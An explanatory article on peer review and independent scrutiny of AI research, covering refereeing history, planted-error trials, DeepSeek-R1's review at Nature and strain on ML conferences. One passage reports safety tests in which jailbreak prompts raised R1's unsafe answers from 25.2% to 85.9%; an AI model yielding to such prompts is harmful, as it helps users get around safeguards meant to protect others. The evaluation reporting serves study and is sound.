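# Peer review and independent scrutiny of fast-moving AI research

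## What peer review is meant to guarantee

In peer review, independent experts judge research in their field, usually before it is published. Journals, academic conferences and funding bodies use it. In most sciences, researchers treat a finding as provisional until it has passed peer review, though the process does less than its reputation suggests. AI research follows this practice only in part, because the companies that train the most capable models announce much of their work in reports that no journal has refereed. Other kinds of scrutiny, such as outside testing and audits, have developed around those reports.

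### The procedure

Authors send a manuscript to a journal, where an editor reads it first. At *Nature*, staff editors with research experience assess how new the work is and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while support staff check ethics and conflicts of interest, as editor-in-chief Magdalena Skipper explained in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (2021). Editors reject many manuscripts at this stage, which researchers call desk rejection. The physicist Dan Elton says in *A Defense of Peer Review* that most rejections are desk rejections.

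If the manuscript passes initial screening, the editor chooses reviewers, also called referees. *Nature* typically uses two or three who can together judge all the methods and conclusions. At most journals the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors never learn who reviewed it. Reviewers owe the authors confidentiality. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, tells them not to discuss the manuscript publicly, keep a copy or take its ideas, and to ask the journal before using an AI system to help with the review.

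Each reviewer then writes a report. The publisher BMC, in *Editorial process after submission*, asks reviewers to assess whether the methods, analysis and interpretation are sound and whether the data fully support them. In practice, reports mix major complaints with minor ones. The reviewers of Kochetkov's *Evolution of Peer Review in Scientific Communication*, whose reports are public, objected that the paper presented opinion as analysis, disputed its main conclusion, supplied two papers on reviewer training that the author had not found, and noted a misspelling of "decision" in a diagram.

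The authors revise the paper and answer the criticisms. The editor may send the new version back to the same reviewers, sometimes for several rounds, and Elton estimates that the whole process takes between three months and a year. At the end the editor accepts the paper, asks for minor or major changes, or rejects it. Under the ICMJE's rules, a journal need not send a paper out for review, need not follow the reviewers' advice to accept or reject it, and can still reject a paper after accepting it. If a paper is rejected, its authors can submit it elsewhere and start again.

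For most of the history of refereeing, journals published the papers they accepted but not the referees' reports. That has begun to change. Springer Nature announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025) that *Nature* would publish the reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts.

### What the procedure is for

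People who defend or attack peer review often have different functions in mind. One is helping editors with limited space choose the papers that matter most, and another is finding errors. The journal *PLOS One* separates the two by telling its referees to judge only the quality of the science and leave readers to work out its importance later.

Review is also supposed to improve the papers that get through. When *Nature* changed its policy, InPublishing quoted Skipper as saying that the purpose of review is "to make the paper better". Review is meant to certify papers too, so that a doctor or judge who cannot assess a study can at least ask whether experts have looked at it. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) treats trust among scientists as the primary value of review and trust in policy decisions as an extension of it.

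Putting methods on record is the function of peer review that gets the least attention. A referee who asks how the authors chose their sample or which statistical test they ran may not be able to check the answer, but the answer goes into the paper, where someone else can. The ICMJE encourages editors to review study protocols and statistical plans and to get authors to make them public. It also says investigators should keep their primary data for at least ten years.

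A review procedure can do well at one of these jobs and badly at another, so "does peer review work?" has no single answer. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, point out that researchers have never agreed on what review is for or what makes a review good, so its success is hard to measure. The ICMJE makes the modest claim that review gives a manuscript a fair hearing, helps editors choose and often improves the reporting.

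### How an optional practice became a requirement

Refereeing is much younger than the scientific journal. Henry Oldenburg, who started the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society of London in 1665, picked the contents himself and kept such tight control that people sometimes called him the journal's author. In *Peer Review* (2020), the historian Melinda Baldwin rejects the popular story that refereeing began with Oldenburg, which she traces to a 1971 sociology article.

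Written referee reports began in 1831, when the polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society should report on each paper and that the society should print their reports. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first referees, and they disagreed so strongly that they had trouble drafting anything both would sign. The society soon gave up printing the reports and kept them as private advice. Referees were expected to warn the society of anything embarrassing, while authors were responsible for the contents of their papers. Scientists started to think of the referee as a guardian of the literature as a whole only towards the end of the century, amid complaints about the number of bad papers.

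Even then refereeing remained optional. Commercial journals such as *Nature* relied on their editors, as did the leading German journals, and their scientific reputations did not suffer. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from the American journal *Physical Review* because its editor had shown it to an outside expert without asking him.

After 1945, public money produced more scientists and more papers, and editors could no longer read everything. The editorial board of *Science* did its own refereeing until the 1950s, when members complained about the workload and began sending papers to outside referees. *Nature* did not do the same until 1973, as Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen in *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018).

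Journals sent papers out to referees because of workload, but Baldwin looks to politics to explain why scientists came to regard unrefereed papers as suspect. US federal spending on research had grown about 25-fold by 1953, and as the economy worsened in the early 1970s, members of Congress asked what the money had bought. John Conlan, a Republican congressman, demanded the referee reports behind grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with the referees' names. The agency's director refused to release the names. At hearings in July 1975, one witness after another described review by fellow scientists as indispensable. The NSF agreed to show applicants the full referee reports on their applications and set up an office to check that its staff took referees seriously. The proposals for closer congressional control failed.

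"Peer review" became the usual name for refereeing in these same years. The term came from medicine and grant panels, and Baldwin thinks the choice of words mattered because it implies that only an author's peers are fit to judge. Other countries were slower to accept the change. In 1989 the editors of the British journal *The Lancet* still insisted that their reviewers were advisers and that Americans asked far too much of the system. By the 1990s few journals anywhere still resisted it. So the idea that review certifies science to the public is only about half a century old, and scientists attached it to a procedure that had developed to advise editors.

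### What reviewers do not check

Reviewers work from the manuscript. They do not normally rerun the experiment, and they rarely see the raw data. An epidemiology commentary, *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, gives the example of a relative risk of 1.07, a negligible effect, that a slip in the analysis turns into 1.70, a large one. If this is one of dozens of estimates in the paper, a reviewer without the data and analysis code has no way to notice the error, and even a reviewer who had them would hardly have time to look. Some medical journals ask an independent statistician to analyse trial data before they accept a paper, but the ICMJE describes this as the practice of some editors, not a general rule.

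Fraud is even harder for reviewers to detect, because competently invented data look like real data. *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk after review, and *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* uses the case to show how poorly the process identifies fabrication. The example is fair, but nobody designed refereeing to catch fraud, as Baldwin points out in *In referees we trust?* (Physics Today, 2017). She also quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, who says acceptance by a journal means that between one and four people have read the paper and noticed nothing seriously wrong with it.

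### How many errors reviewers catch

The remaining errors are those a careful reader could find in the paper itself. Researchers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, planted errors of this kind and counted how many the reviewers found.

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers did better when they did not know the authors' names, or when they had to sign their reports, and neither made any difference. Richard Smith, then the *BMJ*'s editor, reported in *Peer review: reform or revolution?* (1997) that nobody found more than five of the errors and 16% of the reviewers found none.

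*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on the second, larger trial, in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some of them had a day of training or a self-study package between the first paper and the second. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), the team's earlier account, reports that trained reviewers then found about three major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers, but that six months later the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

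| Trial | Reviewers | Errors planted per paper | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee et al. | 420 approached, 221 reported | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 randomised | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major |

These numbers are fairly poor, but they are for a single reviewer, and a journal usually asks two or three. If each of three reviewers had an independent 29% chance of catching any major error, together they would catch about 64%. The true figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to notice the same things. In the second trial, the flaw reviewers caught most often in all three papers was biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments.

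A reviewer does not need to find nine errors to turn a paper down. Schroter and colleagues thought papers this bad should be rejected, and most reviewers recommended rejection. For the first paper, 70% of those who stayed in the trial did so, as did 58% of those who dropped out after one review. The team acknowledged that some reviewers may well have stopped looking once they had seen enough to reject the paper. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, which could have made them either lazier or more careful. On this evidence, individual reviewers are passable at spotting that a paper has serious problems but poor at identifying each one. An author who fixes everything the reviewers mention could easily be left with a paper that still has most of its faults.

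It is unclear how far this applies beyond medicine. Elton found four studies that planted errors in manuscripts, in which reviewers caught between 15% and 34% of the errors, and all four came from two medical journals between 1998 and 2008. Reviewers in other fields have different habits and review different kinds of papers. However, low agreement between reviewers does seem to be common across fields. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34.

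### The case for review anyway

Defenders of peer review reply that much of its effect comes before any reviewer reads the paper, because authors who expect criticism from experts take more care and leave out claims they could not defend. Elton quotes a researcher who describes publishing as a balancing act between making the results exciting enough for the editor and saying nothing the reviewers will reject. If that is right, selection by editors encourages exaggeration and reviewers limit it.

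Deterrence of this kind is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A planted-error trial cannot detect it, because the researchers insert the errors after the authors have finished preparing the paper. Smith complained in 1997 that no one had run the equivalent of a placebo-controlled trial, comparing refereed publication with editors simply printing what they liked. Aczel and colleagues still describe such experiments as difficult, partly because randomly assigning papers to different kinds of review could raise ethical concerns.

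There is better evidence that review improves papers. Elton cites a 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which manuscripts improved on 34 of 35 measures of quality. The largest gains included the discussion of a study's limitations and the use of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists, 90% agreed that review had improved their own work, most often the writing and presentation. These are mostly improvements in reporting. They are useful because they make a paper easier to check and its claims more modest, but they don't ensure that its results are true.

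### Review, replication, testing and audit

People loosely call several other procedures "independent checking", but these procedures test different things. Suppose a company reports in a paper that its AI model refuses 99% of requests for help with a crime.

- In **peer review**, experts read the paper and ask whether the experiment it describes could support the figure. They may object that the test requests were too easy. They do not find out whether the figure is right.
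- In **replication**, other researchers repeat the study independently and see whether they get a similar result. A narrower check is reproducibility: whether others can obtain the reported 99% from the company's own data, code and methods.
- In **testing**, outsiders get access to the model itself and try requests of their own. They can discover failures that the paper never mentioned, but only of the kinds they think to look for.
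- In an **audit**, independent examiners use non-public information, such as internal records, to verify the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. They might find that the company ran the test five times and published the best run.

A paper can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. Only peer review can be done from the paper alone, which makes it little enough work to apply to nearly everything researchers submit.

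In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, researchers usually submit papers to conferences rather than journals. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which are all annual. Authors submit complete papers by a fixed deadline, volunteer reviewers write reports, the authors get a short period to reply, and the organisers accept or reject every paper by a set date. Acceptance counts towards a career much as a journal article does in other sciences, even though two committees given the same paper often disagree about it. Some leading AI conferences also require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist on matters such as experimental design, although Aczel and colleagues note that few people have studied whether the checklists work. The timetable leaves little room for the repeated revisions a journal can demand, so a conference reviewer who wants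 a new experiment often has to either accept the paper without it or reject the paper.

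## Why review of findings fits the building of AI systems poorly

Peer review developed around papers that report findings. A company that trains a new AI model also has a product, which people will use whether or not anyone reviews the paper about it.

### Studying a system and building one

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, distinguished natural science, which studies how things are, from design, which starts from a goal for how things ought to be and devises something to reach it. A scientific claim is true or false, whereas a design works well or badly for a particular purpose in particular surroundings. One of Simon's examples is the sundial, which works as a clock only where the sun shines. Knowing exactly how a sundial is made is therefore not enough to tell whether it will be useful in a particular garden.

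AI companies do both kinds of work, often in the same document. A company may report that its training method raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 16% to 78%, which is a claim about how things are. It may also conclude that the model is fit for release, which is a judgement about a design and depends on who will use the model and what they will try to do with it.

| | Studying a system | Building a system |
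|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | Whether the evidence supports a claim | Whether the system is good and safe enough for a use |
| When their judgement is useful | After the finding, before others rely on it | Before training, internal use and release |
| What they need to see | The manuscript, and ideally data and code | The system, its training records and its safeguards |
| How long the object stays unchanged | Indefinitely, since a published claim stays as printed | Often only weeks or months, until the next update |
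| What the verdict decides | Whether and where the paper appears | Whether the company goes ahead, and on what conditions |
| Who bears the cost of an error | Mainly the authors and researchers who rely on the paper | Users and bystanders as well as the company |

The main problem is timing. If a paper is wrong, the journal can correct or retract it, and the harm done by then is usually tolerable. A company that builds a model makes at least three decisions that are harder to reverse: to spend the money on training it, to let staff use it on the company's own code and research, and to release it to the public. A referee who receives a manuscript after the release cannot influence any of these decisions.

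The AI systems under study also keep changing. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model on which researchers had based about a hundred papers. After complaints, it let researchers keep using it. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could have examined the system those papers described.

The distinction between reporting findings and building systems is not absolute, since a false medical finding can injure patients and journals sometimes publish designs. But a journal that rejects a paper about a drug trial at least withholds information doctors might have wanted before prescribing the drug, whereas rejecting a paper about a chatbot does not take the chatbot out of use.

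### Why companies publish reports without referees

Companies usually describe a new model in a technical report, which they post online themselves. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, Meta for Llama 3 and Alibaba for Qwen2.5. Other researchers cite these reports much as they cite journal articles. The Qwen2.5 report has more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar, though no journal or conference has refereed it.

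Refereeing can take most of a year, and in that time a company may release two or three more models. This delay explains why companies release models before review, but it doesn't explain why most never submit the report, since they could post it on launch day and send it to a journal the following month.

Secrecy is a bigger reason that peer review fits the building of AI systems poorly. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". A conscientious referee would ask for these details. Referees promise confidentiality, but many people qualified to review such a report work for a competitor or may do so next year, so a company would understandably not want to rely on that promise.

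Companies also have little need for what a journal offers. Their engineers already have jobs, so they don't need accepted papers to get one, as young academics do. Customers choose models by trying them or looking at test scores. If citations matter to a company, it gets them without publishing in a journal.

Competitors and academics still examine the reports. They start trying to reproduce an important result within days, and they can be quicker and more thorough than three referees. They do best when the company has released the model and they can afford to try the method, but they can do very little when a claim depends on private data or undisclosed training details.

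### DeepSeek-R1 goes to *Nature*

One company did send its report to a journal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model (LLM), which is a system that generates text. R1 works through problems in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had apparently matched one of OpenAI's best models at low cost, and US share prices fell sharply. The company described its methods in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and submitted the work to *Nature* on 14 February. *Nature* published the refereed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September.

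DeepSeek's main finding concerned the training method. The team started with a general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model produced 16 answers, and each answer received a reward, in simplified form 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

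$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. This procedure produced R1-Zero, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek made R1 itself by adding stages of training, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

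Whether this method produces that improvement is a good question for referees. They were also better placed than usual to answer it, because DeepSeek had released the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone with enough computing power could run the model.

Nature used the occasion to invite other companies to follow. Its editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) pointed out that none of the most widely used models had been through independent review at a research journal. According to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), the editors complained that developers were "marking their own homework" by choosing tests that made their models look good, and that they published too little about risks. A summary of the editorial by the forum cdmHUB also lists less hype among the benefits the editors expected.

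### What the reviewers got

DeepSeek let *Nature* publish the reviewers' reports and the company's replies. Publication was optional because the rule that Nature (2025) announced covers only papers submitted from 16 June 2025. Elizabeth Gibney reports in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to say more about its training data and the model's safety, and to describe the model in less human terms.

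The new information on data is in the paper's supplement, where DeepSeek states that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is not much detail for 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it is on record, and others have used it. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, reproduces the statement in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

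DeepSeek also explained how it tried to keep test questions out of the training data. It removed any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. The team concedes that this filter misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 may be too high. A better check is a test written after DeepSeek trained the model, such as the 2025 AIME. R1 solved 75% of those problems, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems. Its score would presumably have dropped much further if it had mostly memorised the earlier answers.

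In safety tests reported in the supplement, DeepSeek put 1,120 risky questions to several models, then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
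| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

In the main text, Guo and colleagues describe R1's own safety as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, since the figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. However, DeepSeek's filter, which checks users' questions for keywords and has a second model review suspicious conversations, runs separately on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download R1 don't get it. By September, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

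DeepSeek recommends in the supplement that anyone offering R1 as a service add a similar filter. The advice is good but would have been more useful in January, when DeepSeek released the model. Some of the safety comparisons use scores that DeepSeek collected in April. A regulator with these figures before release could have asked DeepSeek to fix the problem first, whereas *Nature*'s referees could only ask it to document the problem.

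The reviewers had limited success in changing the paper's wording. The January preprint's abstract referred to "powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors". The refereed abstract is more informative because it names particular patterns, such as verification and changes of strategy. But the published paper still presents an "aha moment", in which a half-trained model produces those words in the middle of its algebra, and still praises "the power and beauty" of the training method. DeepSeek has since revised the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, to match the journal version closely, so people who read it now may not notice how much the reviewers changed.

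### What review could not settle

When R1 came out, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but accepted that the base model had been trained on web data that included some text generated by them.

In an experiment described in the supplement, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B therefore could not have learned from OpenAI reasoning examples. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. This shows that the method can improve a model's reasoning without any copying, but not whether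 DeepSeek copied anyway, which depends on what happened inside the company. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Gibney that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek had no need to copy.

The refereed version also gave a cost for the first time, $294,000, which newspapers repeated widely. According to the supplement, DeepSeek ran 512 chips for 198 hours to make R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to make R1, or roughly 142,000 chip-hours in all. It added 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. A referee can check this multiplication but not the hours. The total also leaves out the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model, and it does not list the preliminary experiments with smaller models.

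Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, doubts that anyone yet knows how R1 solves problems. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he points out that the training rewards every word of a correct answer, including any dead ends. The written "thinking" may therefore help the model without accurately describing what it does. He also thinks it is impossible in general to tell from a model's answers whether it reasoned or remembered. DeepSeek's result on the 2025 AIME seems to be evidence against plain memorisation, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. Kambhampati still approves of the exercise, because DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" and others can now check and improve the method.

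Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University criticized the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Peng praises the technical work but objects that readers cannot tell where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it or whether it raises copyright problems. The supplement lists how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but the objection still seems right, because the company released only samples of the data for the later training stages, and nobody could rebuild R1 from them.

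Peng writes in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, that DeepSeek's safety tests are thorough but static, whereas real attackers adapt. This criticism is fair, because DeepSeek wrote its 2,232 jailbreak templates in advance. Peng also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible if the model produces something harmful. Responsibility matters, but it is an odd topic to expect in a paper about a training method. Peng's remedies include independent auditing, which a journal cannot carry out.

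Guo and colleagues list R1's inability to use tools such as search engines as a limitation that the next version should address. By the time their paper appeared, DeepSeek had already released an updated R1 in May that supported calling outside tools, and a successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, in August.

### How regulators examine aircraft and drugs

Aviation and drug regulators examine a product before the public uses it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The manufacturer and the agency first settle which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The manufacturer then submits calculations and the results of laboratory and flight tests. The wings, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. For failures that would destroy the aircraft,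 the usual standard is less than one failure per billion flight hours. Significant changes to the design need new approval.

The Food and Drug Administration gets involved even earlier, because a company needs its clearance before testing a new drug on people. After the trials, the company submits data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses. Inspectors may visit the trial sites and the factory. Journal referees almost never do any of this. Any approval is for a particular condition and dose, and the agency can withdraw it later.

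Even under these systems, a powerful regulator can approve a design that the company is no longer building. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power over the aircraft's tail, and investigators later found that key officials at the regulator had not fully understood the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Copying either system for AI would be difficult. A drug trial can be finite because the drug has a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and researchers agree on how to measure success. People use a general-purpose model for legal advice, programming, companionship and thousands of other things, and nobody can run a trial for each.

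Aircraft engineers can also estimate how often each part will fail and combine the estimates, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its training. Passengers don't usually try to make an aircraft fail, whereas many users try to defeat a model's safeguards, and a jailbreak that works on one copy will generally work on every identical copy. An average failure rate is of little use in these conditions, as R1's jump from 25.2% to 85.9% illustrates.

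A regulator can ground a fleet or recall a drug, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them. Examination before release is therefore more valuable for AI than for aircraft or drugs, though it is also harder to do well. Financial auditing, which examines a company's records instead of its product, offers a different approach to scrutiny.

### Research on AI that peer review suits

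Peer review still has a place in AI. Simon himself gave a good argument against drawing too sharp a line between science and design. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, he and Allen Newell said of computer science that "each new machine that is built is an experiment". Once someone has built a system, others can study it much as biologists study an organism.

Several branches of AI research produce findings. Interpretability researchers investigate what happens inside trained models, and evaluation researchers work out how to test them. Referees can often judge the arguments in these fields' papers just by reading them.

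Work on measurement is a good example. Researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring method often caused this appearance. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to score a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, and errors are independent, its chance of scoring rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. A referee can check this with a calculator. The paper was peer reviewed at the NeurIPS conference, which gave it an award.

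The same approach works on R1. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before the reinforcement learning that was supposed to have created them. They also traced part of the growth in answer length to a bias in the training algorithm. These are ordinary corrections to scientific claims, and Liu's team could make them because DeepSeek had released the base model's weights. Outsiders cannot run the same experiment on a model whose weights a company keeps to itself.

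## How conference review copes with volume and speed

Researchers submit most findings of this kind to four conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each now has to judge about 20,000 papers or more in a few months.

### The conference cycle

For its 2027 meeting, ICLR required abstracts by 18 September 2026 and full papers by 25 September, and scheduled the release of reviews for 5 November. The organisers therefore had six weeks after the full-paper deadline to remove ineligible papers, match the rest to suitable reviewers and collect the reviews.

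Typically three to five reviewers score each paper, often from 1 to 10, and they can change their scores after the authors reply. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the exchange and recommends a decision, and more senior chairs decide which papers to accept. The senior chairs have little time for any one paper. Zhong (2026) reports in *Position* that each of them had about 80 submissions at NeurIPS 2024, and thinks this workload pushes them to rely on scores. Senior chairs may also have to reject papers they would have liked to accept, because the venue has limited room for presentations.

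Researchers can usually submit a rejected paper to another big conference within a few months, often with few changes, and a new set of reviewers then spends time on it.

A fixed timetable also leaves little room for accidents. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website these conferences use for reviewing, and published the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reviewers soon reported threats and attempts at collusion. The organisers froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. ICLR (2026) judged that this had worked, because acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. That reflects well on the organisers, but it may also mean that the discussion normally changes few decisions.

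### More papers than experts

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | about 20,500 |
| AAAI-26 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000, including senior members |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 |
| ICML 2026 | 26,600 | – |

NeurIPS received only 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The number of its reviewers comes from a less authoritative source, a conference summary by IntuitionLabs. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that AAAI's submissions roughly doubled in a year. The organisers tripled the committee to keep up and also gave each paper an AI-written review.

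Each conference in the table has roughly one reviewer per submission, but each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer has to write several. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The conference also had 68% more submissions than in 2025 but only 18% more reviewers.

Experienced reviewers are even scarcer than reviewers in general. Conferences find most of their extra reviewers by requiring authors to review, and because the field is growing so fast, many authors are beginners. A committee can triple in size in a year, much faster than the number of people with ten years' experience designing experiments can grow.

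Machine learning research was already growing quickly before AI systems could do much of the writing. Now a user can have them produce something that looks like a research paper without understanding it. At ICLR 2026, many submissions cited papers that did not exist. The organisers used software to search for these references, but it made so many mistakes that at least three people had to check each flagged paper.

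### Limits on submissions

Most of these papers also appear on arXiv, a preprint server. arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteer moderators reject work that falls short of basic scholarly standards. On 1 October 2026 it began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three in progress at once. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

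Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers. He said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that this can delay other people's work by days or weeks. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

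arXiv received another record number of submissions, 42,152, in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the limit by, and the total might have been even higher without it. But the limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large group can easily get around it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted.

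Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets available volunteer time determine how much science enters the record, and that even rejected submissions use up an author's allowance. The limit does hurt someone who writes three good papers in a month, but unlimited submission also burdens everyone waiting in the queue.

ICLR also has quotas. For 2027, nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions, and authors who have never published at a major conference may submit only one paper together unless one of them is a qualified reviewer. If people exceed a quota, ICLR chooses at random which of their papers to reject to bring them back within it, which could be hard on a student whose only paper is co-authored with a prolific professor.

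The 20-paper quota will probably do little, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. Zhong argues that such limits mostly change whose names appear on papers. The first author usually does most of the work, and at ICLR 2025 nobody was first author on more than seven submissions, though the most prolific author had 42 in total. A professor over the limit can leave their name off some papers, and the students will still submit them.

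The rule for newcomers may matter more. ICLR found that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and that reviewed papers in this group were about half as likely to be accepted as papers by committee members. About 40% of the group, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several such papers, so the rule would have removed somewhat less than 8% of submissions. ICLR expects the group to be much larger in 2027, but admits that the rule gives newcomers a reason to offer experienced researchers authorship they haven't earned.

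Shame might also deter careless submissions if conferences published rejected papers with their authors' names. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in conference reviewing and found that 72% thought this could discourage careless AI-written submissions, but only 27% wanted conferences to do it. ICLR has done it from the start and its submissions still rose by 68% in a year, so the effect can't be very large.

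### When two committees judge the same paper

Conferences could cope with volume by reviewing badly. NeurIPS has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who happens to do the reviewing.

In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that went through both, or 25.9%. This rate is worse than it sounds, because most submissions are rejected and two committees can agree on many of those rejections without much insight.

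A better question is how many of the papers one committee accepted the other would have rejected. Let $a$ be the share of papers that each committee accepts and $d$ the share on which they disagree. If both accept the same number, half of the disagreements must be papers that the first accepted and the second rejected. As a share of the first committee's acceptances, that is

$$\frac{d/2}{a}$$

The conference had aimed to accept about 22.5% of papers, which gives 0.1295 / 0.225, or about 57.6%. This is the source of the 57% that *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) and many others quote. The committees actually accepted 44 and 43 of these 166 papers, or about 26%, and at that rate the share falls to about half.

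If the second committee had accepted papers at random, it would have rejected $1-a$ of the first committee's choices, where $a$ is the acceptance rate. That is 77.5% at the lower acceptance rate and 74% at the higher one. At the higher acceptance rate, the real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

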